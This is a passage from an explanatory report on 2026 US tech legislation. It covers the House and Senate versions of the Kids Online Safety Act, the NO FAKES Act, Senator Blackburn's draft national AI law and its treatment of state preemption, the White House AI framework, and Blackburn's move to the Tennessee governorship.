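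In March 2026 Guthrie's committee combined 12 measures, including its own version of KOSA, into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. Guthrie then reached a deal with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. The deal added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, and it let states pass stricter laws. The House passed the package on 29 June by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Guthrie had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes.

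The Congressional Research Service compared the House version of KOSA with the one that the Senate committee approved in August. The main differences are:

| | Senate committee's version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Use reasonable care in designing features, to prevent and mitigate harm | Maintain reasonable policies and procedures to address harm |
| Mental health harms | Eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, anxiety and compulsive use | None listed |
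| Services covered | Includes video games, messaging apps and video streaming | Platforms mainly for sharing users' content, which may leave some of these out |
| When a platform "knows" a user is a minor | It actually knows, or the circumstances fairly imply it | It knows or should have known |
| Deadline for answering reports of harm | 10 days, or 21 for smaller platforms | 10 days for all |

In the example of the video app whose autoplay keeps 15-year-olds awake, the House version would require the company to give users it knows are minors a safeguard that limits features encouraging compulsive use. The company would probably have complied even if many teenagers turned the safeguard off. Under the Senate version, the FTC could still argue that the company should have designed autoplay differently.

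The House version is tougher in a few ways. It has detailed rules on private messages, and state attorneys general could enforce all of it, while KOSA as introduced left the duty of care to the FTC alone. But it leaves out the harms that Blackburn talks about most. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that she had made the duty of care non-negotiable before the House voted.

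Cantwell had a different objection, that the House bill would let social media companies get lawsuits thrown out, including cases like the ones they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. This seems overstated, because the version that passed would not preempt state contract, tort or product liability law, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Pallone said states could pass their own duty of care. Companies might still argue in court that Congress had considered and rejected a duty to design products safely, but a judge would not have to accept that argument.

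### Approval in the Commerce Committee

Cruz held a markup of KOSA on 5 August 2026, thirteen months after Blackburn withdrew from their deal. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote, along with two bills on children's use of AI chatbots and one on AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz, who had sponsored one of the chatbot bills, called KOSA "a major effort to protect children online" and noted that it had 75 co-sponsors.

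The delay fits Zweifel-Keegan's forecast, but Cruz's support suggests that the dispute over the moratorium was no longer a serious obstacle. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) described the vote as unanimous, but a voice vote does not record individual positions. Markey said the same day that he was worried about how officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people (Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026)).

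The committee adopted a substitute text from Blackburn, which replaced the original and kept the features that matter most to her: the duty of care, the full list of harms and the coverage of games and messaging apps. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, proposed making platforms report how much advertising they provide for mental health resources. He withdrew the proposal because the committee's leaders wanted a clean bill, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

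Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, which she called "toothless". But the two chambers had moved closer on other points. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told The Record that the fight over preemption "got resolved" when the House agreed to let states go further. The House had also stopped insisting that platforms be responsible only for users they actually know are minors. Golin took this as a sign that the two sides could settle the duty of care too. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed KOSA for five years without taking a position on it, was less hopeful because "everyone's dug in".

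Thune, a co-sponsor of KOSA, decides whether it gets a vote in the full Senate. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, expected him to hesitate because ending debate takes up scarce floor time. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. KOSA will lapse if the two chambers don't pass the same text before the Congress ends in early January.

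### Free speech and the duty of care

Opponents of the duty of care think it would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. A company that could face an FTC case over eating disorders or depression might hide anything related to them to be safe. Critics told The Record that advice on healthy eating and posts about being gay could disappear. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors.

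Critics on the left worry most about who would enforce it. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, warned that "a Trump FTC" would use the duty for censorship and surveillance. Perrino also pointed out that the meaning of "reasonable" could change from one administration to the next.

The sponsors reply that the duty applies to a platform's design, not to what its users say. In the 2025 version they added the clause against viewpoint-based enforcement, their latest concession to critics, as EDUCAUSE noted in *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*.

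This reply works well for some of the harms. Autoplay at 3am can keep a teenager awake whether the videos are about football or politics, and a company can fix that without judging anyone's speech. It works less well for eating disorders. If a recommendation system keeps showing a girl videos about extreme dieting, the harm depends on what is in the videos, and the obvious fix is to show her fewer of them. The company then has to decide which videos count as extreme dieting, and it may well remove too many.

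The viewpoint clause doesn't solve this problem because it restricts only the government, and a nervous company could still remove lawful posts before any official got involved. The clause should make it harder for the FTC to target LGBTQ+ content openly, but an investigation can pressure a company even if the FTC would lose in court.

The bill says it does not require age verification, but a common claim, which The Record reported as fact, is that the duty of care would require platforms to check users' ages with identity documents or face scans. The Congressional Research Service noted that some platforms might still check ages to protect themselves. The House version raises a similar worry, because a company that "should have known" a user's age has a reason to find out.

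Dropping the duty of care would not end the constitutional dispute. NetChoice, a technology industry group, preferred the House bill but said it suffered from the "same constitutional shortcomings", Roll Call reported. If such groups would object to either version, removing the duty offers less legal protection than House leaders suggest.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act has made less progress. Its sponsors introduced a revised version in 2026, but the Judiciary Committee does not appear to have marked it up, and neither chamber appears to have passed it. Blackburn's quarrel with Cruz does little to explain the slow progress, since he does not chair the Judiciary Committee.

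The main objection is again that platforms would remove too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in June 2025 that the bill would push them to build filters that take down lawful speech. Platforms would have an incentive to over-remove, because they could owe a lot of money for leaving up an unauthorised replica after a valid notice but would lose almost nothing by removing a lawful parody. They would also have to block later uploads of the same clip, so one mistaken removal could keep a parody off a site altogether.

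The sponsors point to the bill's exceptions for parody, satire and news, and to its penalty for knowingly sending a false notice. The counter-notice procedure they added in 2026 is a better answer, but it only helps after the clip has come down. Someone who posts a satirical fake of a candidate a few days before an election might not win the challenge until after the vote.

By mid-2026 the bill's best chance seemed to be a deal with the White House. Blackburn was discussing a compromise in which the White House would support the NO FAKES Act, KOSA and age verification in exchange for preempting some state AI laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Children's safety groups disliked the preemption, and White House officials disagreed among themselves about how far it should go. The compromise also tied the NO FAKES Act, a fairly popular measure,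 to the same dispute over state laws that had wrecked Blackburn's deal with Cruz.

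## Blackburn's draft national AI law and her departure, December 2025 to December 2026

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It called for a task force to challenge those laws in court, a federal review of them, and a proposal for a national law that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump wanted the national law to be "minimally burdensome", according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so preemption depended on Congress, where the Senate had voted 99 to 1 five months earlier to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

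Eight days later Blackburn published a summary of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill that she said would turn the order into law. The name is an acronym for a much longer official title, which promises to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes endorsements from Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, who had attacked her deal with Cruz. In the same release she praised Trump for seeking federal standards instead of "AI amnesty", opponents' name for the moratorium. Her praise was generous, because his order would have lawyers challenge state laws before Congress had passed any protections to replace them.

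Blackburn released the text on 18 March 2026 as a 291-page discussion draft. At a Commerce Committee hearing that day, she said the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. A White House spokesperson did not directly address her proposal. Her office had sent Cruz a copy in advance, but Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* reported that his position was unclear.

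### What the draft would do

Blackburn assembled much of the draft from existing bills. Roll Call traced parts of it to Republicans Josh Hawley and Lindsey Graham and Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch, Maria Cantwell and Chris Coons. KOSA and the NO FAKES Act each make up one of its 17 titles. This gave the package supporters in both parties, but almost every large technology company had something in it to oppose.

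The first title puts a duty of care on AI chatbot developers, who would have to use reasonable care in designing, developing and running a chatbot to prevent foreseeable harm to its users. The FTC would set minimum safeguards. This duty is broader than KOSA's, which protects only minors, and only from a fixed list of harms.

A separate title would let people sue over harm from AI systems in general, as they can over a faulty car. If an accounting firm gave its clients an AI bookkeeper whose error ruined a small business, the owner could sue the developer, and so could the state or federal attorney general. The accounting firm could also be liable if it had substantially modified the system. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that a developer could not use a contract to unreasonably limit its liability.

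To protect minors, the draft adopts Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for anyone under 18 and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. A company whose chatbot solicits sexually explicit conduct from minors, or encourages suicide or self-harm, could be fined up to $100,000 per offence. KOSA requires no age checks, so the package would be much more intrusive for adults than KOSA alone.

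The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. In December, Blackburn had proposed only to narrow it, mainly by denying immunity to platforms that purposefully facilitate criminal content. Full repeal would affect every site that hosts users' posts, whether or not it uses AI.

The copyright rules are among the draft's most disruptive parts. Courts are still deciding how far fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, covers AI training. The draft would declare that unauthorised copying for training is not fair use. Copyright owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could also get a subpoena for the developer's training records without first suing.

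The draft would require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to undergo annual outside audits for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. It would also allow federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Blackburn presents these rules as protection for conservatives. But an audit for political bias might not have caught the false accusation against her that Google's Gemma generated.

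The draft would create a Department of Energy programme to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control or use as a weapon by an adversary. Developers could not deploy such a system until they had complied, and refusing to take part would cost them at least $1 million a day. According to the December edition of the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, large developers would also have had to adopt safety protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The March edition leaves those duties out.

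Blackburn's account of the bill did not always reflect these changes. In her April article, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026), she said the bill would let individuals sue companies that train AI on their data without consent. That right is in the December summary but not in the March one.

### Which state laws it would override

The draft has no general ban on state AI laws. Each title has its own rules on preemption or none at all, and a savings clause (a clause that lists what a law leaves in place) covers the whole bill. The clause protects any "generally applicable law", including common law and the rules that govern particular sectors, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The main effects would be:

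| Kind of state law | Effect of the March draft |
|---|---|
| Fraud, consumer protection, negligence and other general law | Kept by the savings clause |
| Children's online safety and chatbot laws | Overridden where they conflict with the federal rules, but states could protect minors more strongly |
| Older laws on digital replicas, such as the ELVIS Act | Kept |
| Newer laws on digital replicas | Mostly overridden, except for sexually explicit or election-related replicas |
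| Laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI | Overridden in the December outline; the March summary has no such provision |
| Laws written for AI, such as those requiring bias audits or transparency | Many would probably survive |

The last row is the least certain. "Generally applicable" was also the key phrase in the Blackburn–Cruz text, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned that courts may read it in ways legislators don't expect. It wrote that the question in an AI preemption bill is whether a law singles out AI systems. A state law that requires audits of hiring algorithms arguably singles them out.

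But the phrase would put state laws at less risk here than in the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked a state AI law that failed the test. Under Blackburn's draft, a law that failed it would only lose the protection of the savings clause, and a company would still have to show that some federal provision displaced it. If no title covered the subject or conflicted with the state's rule, the law would normally stand. Barnes & Thornburg therefore advised clients not to assume they could wind down their state AI compliance work.

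By repealing Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws, the draft would let states hold platforms liable in cases that federal law now blocks. Blackburn's slogan for the bill, "one federal rulebook", describes it poorly because it would leave so many state rules in force.

### The White House framework

On 20 March, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its own recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It is a short list of aims with no legal force, and the administration wanted Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year.

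The bill and the framework would both protect people from unauthorised digital replicas, shield households from the cost of powering data centres, and require some protection for children. Blackburn's office said in April that her bill would meet the framework's "six key objectives". According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the framework has seven pillars. The seventh is preemption, the subject on which she and the White House disagreed most.

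The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce generally applicable laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, or penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. A state law requiring safety tests for advanced models would probably be preempted under the framework, but might well survive under the March draft.

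They also differ on who should be responsible for harm. The framework relies heavily on giving parents better tools, while Blackburn would make developers responsible for unsafe design. The framework opposes any new federal body to regulate AI, while she would give the Energy Department power to delay a product. They contradict each other on copyright, where the administration believes that training on copyrighted works is legal and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts.

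Blackburn told The Daily Signal that she had discussed the bill directly with Trump. *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) describes her child safety rules as a floor that states could exceed and the White House's as a ceiling that they could not. That contrast is broadly right but slightly too simple, because the White House framework makes an exception for general child protection laws.

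### Supporters and critics

In April Blackburn published statements from more than 20 supporters of the bill (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026). The supporters included record companies, songwriters, bereaved parents, conservative activists and groups worried about advanced AI. They mostly wanted different things from the bill. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network backed the Energy Department's testing because he thought AI systems far more capable than humans might be possible. Music publishers wanted AI companies to pay for the songs they train on.

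Some of the listed supporters gave only limited support. The Motion Picture Association said it "appreciates Senator Blackburn's commitment" to creators but did not endorse any particular provision. The Alliance for Secure AI called parts of the bill a strong starting point for negotiation.

The most detailed attack was *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. It objected that the Energy Department could demand a model's weights, the file of numbers that contains everything the model has learned, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The department has a poor record of keeping intruders out. It suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against handing over the weights but a weaker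 one against mandatory testing, since officials could in principle test a model on the developer's own computers.

The Foundation also thought Congress should leave testing voluntary. It said Washington had settled that debate by setting up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that works with companies by agreement. But five months later, Senate leaders of both parties were negotiating a federal power to block unsafe models.

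Its criticism of the copyright provision is harder to answer. The draft treats AI output that "derives from" copyrighted works as infringing but does not define the phrase. Courts normally ask whether a new work is substantially similar to an old one. Every sentence a language model writes derives from its training data in some sense, so a broad reading could make ordinary output illegal even when it resembles no existing work. Blackburn could protect songwriters from imitation without so broad a provision.

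The Foundation complained that product liability claims traditionally belong to state law, and cited a 1938 Supreme Court decision that there is no "federal general common law". That decision limits the law that federal judges can make on their own, but Congress can, and often does, create a right to sue by statute.

Loring and Ryan (2026) argued in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* that the December version contradicted its promise of relief from burdensome state rules by adding audits, reports and several new ways to sue. They noted that technology companies opposed the bill because they feared overregulation, while progressive groups feared losing state consumer protections. The March draft gave progressive groups less to fear, because its summary no longer included the December override of catastrophic-risk laws.

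### Did Blackburn reverse her position?

In July 2025 Blackburn said Congress could not block states from protecting people until it had passed preemptive federal laws such as KOSA and an online privacy framework. Eight months later she promised to "solve the patchwork of state laws", much as Cruz had. Judging by these statements alone, she seems to have reversed her position.

The bill mostly meets her condition. Where it overrides state law, it substitutes a federal rule, such as KOSA or the NO FAKES Act. Even the December provision on catastrophic risk would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Most of the bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, so states would not wait years for protections that might never arrive, though there could be a gap while the FTC wrote its rules.

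The main omission from the March summary is a comprehensive privacy law, though the summary does include limits on how platforms use minors' data. Blackburn had named a privacy framework as one of the laws that must come first. The draft doesn't override state privacy laws in general, so Californians, for example, would keep their state privacy rights.

The draft is therefore consistent with what she had said since May 2025. The Blackburn–Cruz text was her departure from that position, because it would have blocked state laws for five years with no federal replacement.

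It is less clear how much preemption she would have accepted in a final deal. She told Mitchell that her red lines were the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act, and that she expected "additions and subtractions" elsewhere. If the White House had accepted her child safety bills in the trade under discussion in mid-2026, she might have agreed to override many more state laws than her draft would have.

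### The autumn 2026 talks

Blackburn does not appear to have formally introduced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In April she hoped for a law by the fall and called her draft "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) judged the draft unlikely to advance as written but expected parts of it to return in narrower bills. In August, Cruz's committee approved KOSA and two chatbot bills separately, which roughly matched that forecast.

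The House had rival plans. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covered the most powerful models and provided for licensed private organisations to verify developers' safety.

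In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar took over the search for a compromise. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the terms under discussion in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. States would be unable to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

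Rozen named Cantwell as a fourth senator who had weighed in, but did not name Blackburn. The terms resemble parts of Blackburn's draft, especially the duty of care and the power to hold back a dangerous model. She may have influenced them, but there is no good evidence that she shaped the talks. Hawley had proposed federal testing before she adopted it, and a duty to prevent catastrophes is far narrower than her duty to prevent any foreseeable harm to users.

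Cruz had already cancelled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and that Trump still opposed regulation. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that."

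In early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a national AI law. Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet", published that month, described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Blackburn's draft was not among them. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so on that point at least they were closer to her draft than to the White House framework.

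### Election as governor

Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee on 3 November 2026 with 45.5 percent of the vote. Jerri Green, a Democrat on the Memphis City Council, took 43 percent and an independent took 9.3 percent, according to *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026). The margin was narrow for a Republican in Tennessee. John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Skinner that the state had shifted 10 to 12 points toward the Democrats.

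Blackburn has to resign from the Senate to take office as governor, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). Tennessee's governor fills Senate vacancies by appointment, so the timing of her resignation will decide who picks her successor. If she leaves early, the current governor, Bill Lee, will make the choice. Before the election she wanted to make the appointment herself, according to Rau's *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate* (2026). Motycka's *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* reported that she would probably resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January, which would let her do so.

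The appointee will serve until voters fill the seat in November 2028. Possible appointees include Tennessee congressman Tim Burchett; former Knox County mayor Glenn Jacobs; and Damon Hininger, who used to run the prison company CoreCivic and donated to Blackburn's campaign. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth had also been mentioned, but Parks (2026), in *Hegseth not being considered for Blackburn's Tennessee Senate seat*, reported just after the election that he was out of the running. Coverage of the contest includes little about where any of them stands on AI or children's online safety.

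Whoever gets the seat will not automatically chair her subcommittees. The Commerce and Judiciary committees will fill those posts when they organise for the new Congress in January, and neither appears to have named a replacement by early December. The Judiciary subcommittee will also need a new senior Democrat, because Klobuchar was elected governor of Minnesota on the same day.
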